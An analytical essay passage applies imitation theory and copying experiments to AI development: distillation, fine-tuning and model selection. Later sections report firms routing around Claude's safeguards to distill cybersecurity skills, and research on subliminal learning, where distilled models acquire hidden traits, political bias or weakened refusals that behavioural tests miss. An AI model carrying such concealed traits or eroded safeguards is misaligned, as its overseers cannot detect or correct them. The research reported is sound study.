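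$$\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,C) = 0.5\operatorname{Cov}(T,C) - 0.1\operatorname{Var}(C) = 0.056 - 0.018$$

The first term is positive only because the same people tend to have both the net and the charm. If fishers copy the net from one role model and the charm from another, but still judge each role model by total payoff, the charm initially spreads just as fast. Separate copying then tends to weaken the association between the two traits, and without that association the charm declines. If fishers could tell how much each trait contributes to the catch, the charm would decline from the start, by 1.8 points per unit of time.

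In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson take a model of imitation that leads to the replicator dynamics and extend it to a population with several groups. Norms that benefit a group can then spread between groups, and because norms can be copied separately, those with different origins can combine.

### Copying that changes the trait

The covariance result assumes accurate copying. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use the more general *Price equation*, which adds a term for the average change in a trait when people copy it. They respond to anthropologists such as Dan Sperber, who argue that people reconstruct what they observe, so their own habits of thought influence culture more than their choice of role model does.

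One of their examples is farm leases in Illinois, where landowners and farmers mostly split the crop evenly or two to one. In the model, a learner who sees an intermediate split infers something closer to one of these two contracts. Soon almost everyone holds one of the two ideas, and further reconstruction changes little. If users of one contract are slightly more likely to serve as role models, that contract spreads approximately according to the replicator equation.

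This works because learners in the model always infer something on the same side of the dividing line as the contract they saw. If 6% of those who copied the favored contract learned the other one by mistake, a 5% advantage in attracting learners wouldn't be enough to keep the favored contract in use.

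## Do people copy successful others in experiments?

Participants in experiments often copy successful others, but usually in only some of their decisions. How often they do it depends on what they can see and how well they understand the game. Much of the evidence comes from Cournot markets, because the rules being tested lead to different outputs there. Vega-Redondo proved that copying the most profitable rival leads to the competitive outcome. Choosing the best reply leads instead to the Nash equilibrium, where firms produce less.

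### Showing people their rivals' profits

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 people into markets of four firms for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In each period, a participant had a 2/3 chance of being allowed to change output. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms maximized their joint profit, 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome. The five versions of the experiment differed in what participants knew.

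| Knew demand and costs | Saw each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 82.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 91.6 |
| Partly | Yes | 96.4 |
| No | No | 93.6 |
| No | Yes | 138.9 |

People produced more when they saw rivals' results, whether they knew the market or knew nothing about it. The comparison between the top two rows is the most informative because both groups had a calculator that gave them the best reply, and they differed only in whether they saw individual outputs and profits.

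An output close to 99 would be weak evidence of copying by itself, since people who saw only their own profit, and so couldn't copy anyone, averaged 93.6. The output of 138.9 doesn't fit simple copying, because every unit loses money at that level and copying the most successful firm would have reduced output. Huck and colleagues suspect that these participants had trouble understanding the situation.

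Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, considered three ways people might behave in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, following a firm that sets a good example for the group leads to the highest joint profit, and forming beliefs about rivals' behavior and responding to those beliefs leads to the Nash equilibrium. The experiment had three treatments that gave participants different information, each meant to encourage one of these behaviors, and the results largely fitted the predictions. So copying need not make a market competitive if people choose whom to copy by something other than profit.

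### Copying rivals or people in the same position

In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) tested whether it matters whom people observe. Their 162 participants played a three-firm game for 60 periods in populations of nine. Each person had a fixed role, X, Y or Z, and every period the nine were split at random into three groups with one person in each role. They chose among five actions labeled a to e, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. Profit per unit was 120 minus the group's total output, but participants didn't know this, so they couldn't calculate a best reply.

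After each period, some participants saw the actions and profits of the two rivals in their group. Others saw those of the two people who had the same role in other groups, and the rest saw both.

As in the earlier example of this market, someone who raises output above the Nash level of 30 earns less than before but more than the two rivals. If people copy their rivals, they therefore copy the higher output, and output rises towards 40, where profits are zero. People with the same role in other groups still earn more than the person who raised output, so they have no reason to copy the increase. Copying people in the same role therefore leads to the Nash output of 30 and a profit of 900.

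The table shows average profits in the last 30 periods. 80% of the time, the simulated agents copied the best result they saw. Otherwise, they chose at random.

| Whose results they saw | Participants' profit | Simulated agents' profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' | 605 | 205 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Same role's | 805 | 855 |

Participants' profits are in the predicted order, and the differences are statistically significant. But people who saw their rivals stayed far from the competitive outcome. The 805 in the bottom row doesn't show that copying led people to the Nash equilibrium, because people choosing among the five actions at random would have earned about 855 on average. The differences between treatments are better evidence because all three used the same game.

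The individual decisions show how mixed the behavior was:

| What participants chose next | Saw rivals | Saw same role | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action with the best result they had seen | 41.2% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| Another action that had done better than their own | 2.3% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Their own action, although another had done better | 18.1% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| An action that had done worse than their own | 5.3% | 8.5% | 10.9% |
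| An action they had not just seen | 33.1% | 41.5% | 26.5% |

The top row overstates copying because it includes people who already had the best result and kept their action. Overall, 58% of choices fitted the rule "copy the best or stay as you are", compared with 35% of simulated random choices. About one participant in ten followed the rule in more than 80% of decisions.

The bottom row is a problem for models that assume people very rarely experiment. In a population of nine, for instance, the method for ranking strategies under the Fermi rule requires a rate of experimentation far below 1 in 81. Here about a third of all choices were actions that the participant hadn't just seen. In some cases the participant may have been returning to an action that had worked earlier, but the true rate of experimentation is probably still much too high for that method.

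### Do people respond to the size of the gap?

Under pairwise proportional imitation, people should copy more readily when the role model is further ahead. Apesteguia and colleagues found this pattern. Among participants who saw their rivals, each additional 100 points in the gap between their own profit and the best profit they saw raised the chance of changing action by about 5 percentage points. The effect was 1 percentage point for people who saw others in the same role and 2 percentage points for people who saw both groups.

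Among those who changed, a larger gap also made them more likely to choose the best action. Some of this effect is automatic, because someone who already has the best result has a gap of zero and can only switch away from the best action.

These results support the idea that people respond to the size of the gap, and Apesteguia and colleagues consider them strong support for Schlag's rule. But they don't show that the response is strictly proportional, as the replicator equation requires. The main estimates assume a straight line, and an S-shaped curve gave essentially the same results, so the data don't distinguish proportional copying from something like the Fermi rule. People also changed action less often when their own profit was higher, even if the gap was the same. That would happen if they copied out of dissatisfaction, but not under proportional imitation.

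People copied rivals more readily than people in the same role, which is odd because participants didn't know that the game was symmetric. For all they knew, a rival's action could have paid them something quite different. In an earlier version of the paper, Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that this may be because people care about their income relative to that of the people they compete with. In a questionnaire, 39 of the 54 participants who saw their rivals said that the rivals' payoffs had influenced them.

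### Copying may not last

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 periods. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) extended play to 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Its 72 participants played in markets of two or three firms, with new rivals every 400 periods. Participants saw everyone's output and profit in their own market but didn't know how profits depended on outputs. The table gives median output per firm.

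| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| *Highest joint profit* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | 3 | 2.67 |
| *Competitive outcome* | 6 | 4 |
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

In the first 50 periods, output was well above the Nash equilibrium, as in the earlier experiments. It then fell below the Nash level. In the last 400 periods, the median profit in two-firm markets was 68.5, when the most both firms could earn at once was 69 each. Three-firm markets also became less competitive, but they varied a lot and most stayed well short of full collusion.

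Friedman and colleagues attribute the change to a switch from copying the most profitable firm to matching the others' average output. In a two-firm market, these rules differ only for the larger producer. If one firm produces 5 and the other 3, the larger one earns more as long as the price is above cost. It would stay at 5 if it copied the more profitable firm, but drop to 3 if it matched the other firm's output. In the three-firm markets, the estimated weight on the highest output fell from 0.66 in the first 50 periods to zero in the last 50, while the weight on the average rose from about zero to 0.56.

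Matching makes collusion possible because a firm that raises its output gains only until the others follow. Participants also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction after their profit rose and to reverse direction after it fell. When two firms that match each other cut output, both earn more, so they keep cutting.

Participants didn't reach this outcome by working out the game. In a paid quiz, twelve participants from two-firm markets had to say whether an output of 3 or 6 would earn more against a rival producing 3. All twelve chose 6, although 3 is the best reply.

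The number of results people see seems to matter more here than the time they have to think. The first 50 periods took under four minutes, compared with over an hour in earlier experiments, yet behavior was much the same. An experiment that stops after 50 periods may therefore end just before people stop copying.

### One switch, several explanations

It is often hard to tell why somebody switched. In the earlier game, where agents can help each other at a cost to themselves, a person who stops helping after seeing non-helpers earn more may have copied them. The switch could also be *conditional cooperation*, which means helping only if enough others do, or a best reply by someone who realizes that helping never increases their own earnings. The table shows what each explanation predicts in four situations.

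| Situation | Copying those who earned more | Conditional cooperation | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped; most others didn't and earned more | Stop helping | Stop helping | Stop helping |
| Helped; most others did too, but a non-helper earned most | May stop | Keep helping | Stop helping |
| Didn't help; most others did and earned less | Keep not helping | Start helping | Keep not helping |
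| Helped; most others didn't, and their payoffs are hidden | No reason to stop | Stop helping | Stop helping |

Only the last situation clearly separates copying from best reply, so an experiment has to vary what people see. Hiding how payoffs arise also helps, because people can't calculate a best reply without knowing the game. In the experiment with fixed roles, people in the same role never met, so those who copied others in their role weren't reciprocating.

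Statistical estimates can suggest copying even when nobody looks at anyone else. Huck and colleagues estimated how far people moved from their last output $q$ towards the best reply $r$ and towards their rivals' average output $a$:

$$q' - q = \beta_0 + \beta_1(r-q) + \beta_2(a-q), \qquad r = 49.5 - 1.5a$$

For people who knew the market but saw only their rivals' total output, the estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.43$ and $\beta_2 = 0.34$. They may have partly copied the average, but choosing outputs at random around some fixed level would look similar. Someone who happened to choose a low output will probably choose a higher one next time, and so will move towards the others without paying them any attention. The equation describes this random behavior with $\beta_1 = 0.4$ and $\beta_2 = 0.6$, which are not very different from the actual estimates.

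A better test is how people respond when the rivals' average rises by one unit, which is $\beta_2 - 1.5\beta_1$ in the equation. This response is 1 for people who copy the average, 0 for people who choose at random and −1.5 for people who choose the best reply. The estimated response is about −0.3, so these participants leaned slightly towards the best reply.

For participants who also saw individual profits, the equation included the output of the most profitable firm, with an estimated weight of 0.11. Random choice would give a weight of zero, so this is evidence of copying, though the effect is small.

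Friedman and colleagues checked their method on simulated agents whose rules they knew. It correctly identified agents who copied the most profitable firm and agents who matched the average. But when the equation left out the best reply, simulated best repliers in three-firm markets appeared to put a weight of 0.51 on the highest output, not far from the 0.66 estimated for participants early on. The case for copying therefore depends on other evidence that participants weren't choosing best replies, such as the quiz and how rarely median choices matched the best reply.

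### Cooperation among neighbors

The same problem affects experiments on the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had people play this game with their neighbors on a virtual grid. The chance of copying a neighbor rose with the payoff difference, roughly following the Fermi rule. People also changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume.

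*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed data from three experiments of this kind, including that one, and found no significant evidence that people copied neighbors who earned more. The data fitted *moody conditional cooperation* better, meaning that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just cooperated, but mainly if they had just cooperated themselves.

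The same behavior can produce both findings. Payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma depend on who cooperated, so people who react only to their neighbors' actions may seem to be reacting to payoffs. A copying curve fitted to such data describes how often people switch at each payoff difference, but it doesn't show that the difference made them switch. It is therefore risky to use a value of $\beta$ from these experiments in a model where agents respond to payoffs alone.

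### Who copies success, and when?

Some people attend mainly to what the majority does, and others mainly to how well others do. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, identified participants of each type and then put people of the same type together in a social dilemma. Groups that looked at the majority cooperated considerably more than groups that looked at success. We would expect this if people use the information they look at, since the most successful person in a group where only some people cooperate is usually someone who doesn't.

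Copying success is easier to identify when people don't affect each other's payoffs, because they then have nothing to reciprocate. Mesoudi (2011), in *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies*, had participants design virtual arrowheads and let them view other people's designs and scores. They mostly combined trial and error with copying successful designs, and rarely followed the majority or copied at random. Participants who more often copied successful designs did better, largely because of a minority who copied the best member of their group in more than half of their trials. Most participants would have done better by copying more.

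People also copy the most successful firm less when they understand the task better. Among Huck and colleagues' participants who saw individual profits, 6 of the 24 who knew demand and costs moved measurably towards the most profitable firm's output, compared with 18 of the 24 who knew nothing about the market. People who could calculate the best reply mostly moved towards it, though seldom all the way.

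## Do AI developers copy whatever performs best?

AI developers often copy strong models, but they also favor models that are cheap to run, well known or easy to copy. What they can copy depends on what the original developer has made public. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, while others only let users send requests and see the answers.

| Channel | What the copier needs | What it transfers |
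|---|---|---|
| Distillation: training on another model's outputs | The outputs | The behavior those outputs show |
| Fine-tuning: training a published model further | The weights | Everything the original learned, partly changed by the new training |
| Merging: combining the weights of several models | The weights of all of them | A blend of what they learned |
| Adopting a published method | A paper or code | A way of building models, without any learned abilities |

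Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of a model. Distillation transfers only part of the original's behavior (and sometimes traits nobody meant to copy), but that part can be valuable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI firm, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% (The Economist, October 2026, republished by Hindustan Times). Merging seems to matter less. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found it much rarer than other ways of deriving one published model from another.

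### Distillation campaigns

Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but disputes arise when competitors do it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of training on answers from its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

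Such a fast switch suggests MiniMax wanted to copy the best model. But 24 hours leaves little time for testing, so MiniMax may have relied on Anthropic's reputation or published results rather than its own comparison. It also left more than half of its traffic where it was.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger figures for five firms. The daily averages in the table assume each firm was active throughout the period.

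| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These numbers come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports US limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people see the problem. The numbers also measure how much the firms used Claude, not how much their models learned from it. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

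According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the strongest Claude model on general release. Fable's safeguards made this hard, so Zhipu switched to another Claude model and to a rival US company's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview models, which the general public cannot use. If this account is right, copiers choose the best model they can copy, which may not be the best that exists.

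Some evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a November 2026 report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

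Copiers don't always use the newest model. A paper from February 2026 describes training a small model on plans written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Alibaba's researchers had already used in a paper from April 2025. The work may have started long before publication, but an older model can also be good enough for a narrow task.

When US officials raised the issue in July 2026, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Anthropic also calls distillation generally legitimate, so the disagreement is mainly about permission and scale. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale.

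Anthropic has made copying harder. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which is less useful for training, and Anthropic uses classifiers to look for requests that seem to belong to a distillation campaign. The Economist reports that Anthropic also charges for some requests that Claude refuses. Anthropic says its new measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though they may not work for long. They might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

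### Do copiers only follow?

A developer that only distills cannot introduce an ability that no other model has, just as imitators cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. The Economist compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. It cites researchers' estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, puts the usual delay at roughly four to six months.

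A simple model helps to interpret these estimates. Suppose the leaders' ability grows at a constant rate $g$. The followers improve at a rate $h$ through their own work, and copying adds $k$ times their distance from the leaders. The gap $G$ then follows

$$\dot{G} = g - h - kG$$

It settles at $(g-h)/k$, and dividing by $g$ gives the lag in units of time:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{k}\Bigl(1-\frac{h}{g}\Bigr)$$

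The lag alone doesn't show how much of the followers' progress comes from their own work. A lag of five months could mean that followers make no progress of their own and $k$ is 0.2 per month, or that their own work gives them half the leaders' rate of progress and $k$ is 0.1 per month.

If all copying stopped while $h$ was still below $g$, the gap would keep growing. In this model, a gap that doubles and then stays the same means $k$ has halved. Khan's estimate would fit if followers could no longer distill but still learned from published methods, or it may describe only the first year or so. If Anthropic's countermeasures have removed most of the data and distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, the lag should increase over the next few model releases.

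The leaders have no better model to distill, so they need another source of new abilities. They increasingly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem, and training strengthens the behavior that worked. This is expensive because many attempts fail. A distiller can train on the successful behavior without running the failed attempts.

The Economist says that American firms spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, attributes similar figures to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That estimate covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and its 55% figure for late 2026 is a projection. It also includes all *post-training*, meaning everything after a model's initial training on large amounts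 of text. If The Economist relied on the same estimate, its claim is less certain than it sounds.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers also come up with methods of their own. AI Under Heaven describes them as the world leaders in research on making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention as an example. Developers elsewhere can copy these methods too. But the article says that most of this research goes into products that imitate American ones.

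The number of talented researchers is weaker evidence. The Economist notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, as measured by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States. Qian cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did.

A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

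At least one large firm has decided against copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 not to distill other companies' models. According to a Chinese technology publication's paraphrase, he argued that distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leaders but would hardly let ByteDance surpass them. AI Under Heaven also mentions a report that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which a company with other revenue can withstand for a while. In most models of copying, imitators respond only to current payoffs, so they would never make this choice.

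### Which published models do developers build on?

Copying is easier to observe when developers publish their models' weights. Most publish them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download a model, change it and upload the result. Laufer and colleagues used its records to draw family trees of 1.86 million models. If developers chose models by performance alone, the highest-scoring models should have the most descendants.

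Broad trends are partly consistent with this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's Llama models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Chinese models overtook American ones on public leaderboards during the same period, and Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption.

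But the Chinese model that took the lead on the Arena leaderboard in December 2024 was DeepSeek's V3, not a Qwen model. V3 is in the largest size class, with over 250 billion weights, so it is expensive to run. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads in that class. Models with under 10 billion weights make up about 75% of all downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen leads there with 44%. Developers seem to look for a good model of a size they can afford to run.

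Among models of the same size, popularity is a poor guide to performance. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested over 2,000 models from four families. Within each family, the models cost the same to run. In every family they found rarely downloaded versions that did better than the most popular ones:

| Family | Popular version, mathematics | Best version, mathematics | Gain over all tasks combined |
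|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen 7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 0.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 14.0 points |
| Llama 8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 3.4 points |

Luck may explain some of the smaller gains, because each model's score on the combined 2,500-question test has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, and the best version is the highest scorer among hundreds. But luck can hardly explain a gain of 14 points.

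*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) likewise found that popular models did not consistently outperform less popular ones. The correlations between popularity and performance were very weak and became slightly negative after fine-tuning.

One reason may be that developers can't see the payoffs. Kahana and colleagues found that over 90% of the better versions had no documentation of the results that made them stand out. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909. Descriptions of the most downloaded tenth had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%, and included more code examples and links to papers. Whether a description reported test results was barely related to popularity, but Wu and colleagues did not include the scores themselves. Better documentation also may not be the cause of popularity,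 since well-funded developers may have both more users and more time to write.

The evidence that licenses matter is weaker. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the most downloaded and most liked models mostly have permissive licenses, which place few limits on reuse. But two permissive licenses make up over 60% of all the licenses Laufer and colleagues recorded, so we would expect most popular models to have permissive licenses even if users ignored licenses.

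Lambert and Brand attribute Llama's earlier success partly to a permissive license, whereas Laufer and colleagues class the Llama licenses as commercial and restrictive. Either way, the terms did not prevent developers from building many models on Llama. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derived models had a different license from their parent model, usually a less restrictive one, even where this might violate the parent's terms.

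Other traits also change in a consistent direction. Derived models tend to support fewer languages and move towards English, and their descriptions get shorter. As a result, two models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, at least in the information developers publish. If the changes were random copying errors, each model would be closer to the parent than to the other. Developers apparently adapt popular models to similar needs.

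### How reliable are downloads and scores?

Download counts exaggerate the popularity of some models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out that a widely used program automatically downloads one old model whenever its developers test their code. They therefore counted at most one download of each model per user per day, and for many comparisons they counted only downloads within a year of a model's release.

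Kahana and colleagues state that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads, which would be about 30 models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 2,875 of the most downloaded models made up just under half of downloads. The two studies cover different periods and count differently, but the 95% figure still looks too high.

Developers can influence performance scores. On Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test several private versions there and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

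Publishing only the best of many results inflates the score, even if all the versions tested are equally good. If random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who copies the model with the highest published rating may therefore be copying the company that tested the most versions.

Ratings also depend on what Arena tries to measure. When Arena began adjusting for the style of answers by default in May 2025, Lambert and Brand had to raise earlier ratings by 59.2 points to make them comparable with later ones.

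Developers can run their own tests, but small tests are misleading when there are many candidates. Of 500 models that each answer 60% of questions correctly, about 23 will get at least nine out of ten right by luck. Kahana and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing a model from the Llama family:

| How the developer chooses | Average accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| At random | 60.1% |
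| Best official version | 71.3% |
| Highest score, 10 questions per model | 66.5% |
| Highest score, 50 questions per model | 70.5% |
| Kahana and colleagues' method, 10 questions per model on average | 72.5% |
| The same method, 50 questions per model on average | 73.6% |
| Best version available | 74.7% |

A developer who copies whichever version scores highest on ten questions does worse than one who takes the best official version. Even 50 questions per model aren't enough. So it can make sense for a developer who can't test much to rely on a well-known model, as it did for Ellison and Fudenberg's agents, who used popularity as a substitute for memory.

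Kahana and colleagues' method does better with the same number of questions because it concentrates them on fewer models. After a short first round, it keeps only 100 models and uses the remaining questions to distinguish between those. It gives all models still being compared the same questions, so that none benefits from an easier test.

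## What do imitation models predict for a population of copied AI systems?

To apply imitation theory to AI development, we must first decide what its terms refer to. The table gives a natural reading of each term and the main weakness of that reading.

| Term | In AI development | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A way of building a model, including its data, methods and safeguards | Copiers often get only part of it |
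| Payoff | What the developer gains, such as revenue | Copiers mostly see test scores and popularity |
| Role model | A model whose outputs, weights or methods others can copy | Most developers watch the same few |
| Population | All developers who might copy one another | Very few compete at the frontier |

The theory fits developers who fine-tune published models better than it fits the few who compete at the frontier. Fine-tuners are numerous, copying costs them little, and they have many role models to choose from. Developers in both groups rarely know what a model earns its developer, so the test score replaces the payoff in the replicator equation, much as prestige did in Henrich's model.

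### Which results survive?

With ten frontier developers, one developer switching approaches changes an approach's share by ten percentage points, so the replicator equation describes at most an average over many possible histories. The results for small populations still apply, including the chance that a better approach disappears before it spreads. Copying cannot introduce an approach that nobody uses, whatever the size of the population.

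Frontier developers also watch the same leaders rather than randomly chosen peers. Suppose every developer who revises copies the top-ranked developer. If $x$ is the share using the leader's approach, then $\dot{x} = 1-x$, and the approach rises from 10% to 90% in $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ revisions per developer, however small its lead. With random role models, pairwise proportional imitation and an advantage of 0.1, the same rise takes about 44 revisions per developer. If the leader ranks first because of a lucky score, every developer who revises mistakenly copies its approach.

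Copying also costs money. Suppose a developer copies only if the payoff gap exceeds a cost $c$, at a rate equal to the gap minus $c$. Then nobody copies a worse approach, but an approach that is less than $c$ behind can survive indefinitely, even if it is strictly dominated. The replicator equation no longer holds, because the net rate of switching isn't linear in the payoff gap.

The Price equation still applies when copies differ from the original, with its extra term for how traits change in copying. Developers who learn from several models can also create a new kind of model by combining existing components in a way nobody has before, such as one firm's training method with another firm's data, though this kind of copying still cannot create a new component.

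### A safety practice that costs two points

A trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with payoff. Even a trait that no benchmark measures can therefore become more common if the models that have it score above average, or less common if they score below average.

Suppose a safety practice lowers a model's score by 2 points out of 100. Let $s$ be the share of developers who use it, and let $g$ be how many points ahead of the others they would be without it. If developers copy at a rate equal to the score gap (with scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), then

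$$\dot{s} = s(1-s)\,\frac{g-2}{100}$$

The practice spreads if its users are otherwise more than two points better.

For example, suppose 20% of developers have a strong training method that scores 80, and the rest have a weak one that scores 70. Three quarters of the strong group and a quarter of the weak group use the safety practice, so 35% of all developers use it. Then $g$ is about 3.5, so the practice spreads at first. If developers always copy whole models, its share peaks at 53% after 37 units of time. By then most developers have the strong method, and those among them who leave out the practice score two points more. The share falls back to 35% by time 86 and to 10% by time 165.

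Imperfect copying can prevent even the temporary rise. Initially, developers copy models that have the practice at a rate of about 1% of the population per unit of time. If more than a third of those copies lack the practice, it declines from the start. Such losses seem likely in distillation, because a firm that wants mathematical ability will collect worked solutions, which rarely show a model refusing a dangerous request. But a benchmark that awarded more than two points for the practice would make it spread.

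### Traits nobody meant to copy

Distillation can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait.

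Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that subliminal learning is real but varies by model and trait. In their most extreme case, the teacher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen model instructed to love Donald Trump. A student trained on numbers generated by that teacher mentioned Trump in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect overall, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after learning from teachers that favored those animals.

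One of their results shows that training on numbers alone can weaken a model's habit of refusing to answer. Qwen normally declines 20% to 25% of questions about favorite politicians. Students of teachers with a favorite politician declined less often, while students of ordinary teachers did not change. This is a mild habit in a small model, so we can't infer from it how well stronger safeguards would hold up.

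A developer would struggle to find the problem by inspecting the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the intended task. It also reports hidden transfer in all eight new tasks tested, though with large differences between traits. When the task was to summarize text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

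Hidden traits may also spread in groups. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found clusters of related traits that recur across models and types of training data. Selection for one trait could then spread related traits too, even if no developer had looked for them.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten rounds of distillation, with each student generating the numbers used to train the next. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, each copy lost about a tenth of the remaining trait on average. At that rate, selection can spread a hidden trait for a while by favoring the models that carry it, but once every model descends from those carriers, nothing offsets the loss from copying.

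Behavioral tests can miss a trait that survives copying. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction the models had received in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding a student's difference to the original model made that model mention owls, even without the instruction.

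These chains probably overstate how well hidden traits survive. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, which gave the students more to learn from. Every student also started from a fresh copy of the same original model.

That shared origin seems to matter a lot. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as judged by the measure used to train the teacher. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that the effect does not appear when the two models have different origins. Vo and colleagues cite a newer result in which ordinary text carried a trait between different architectures, so having different origins isn't complete protection. Still, a firm that distills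 a rival's model into its own is probably less exposed to the effect than one that trains a model on the outputs of a closely related model.

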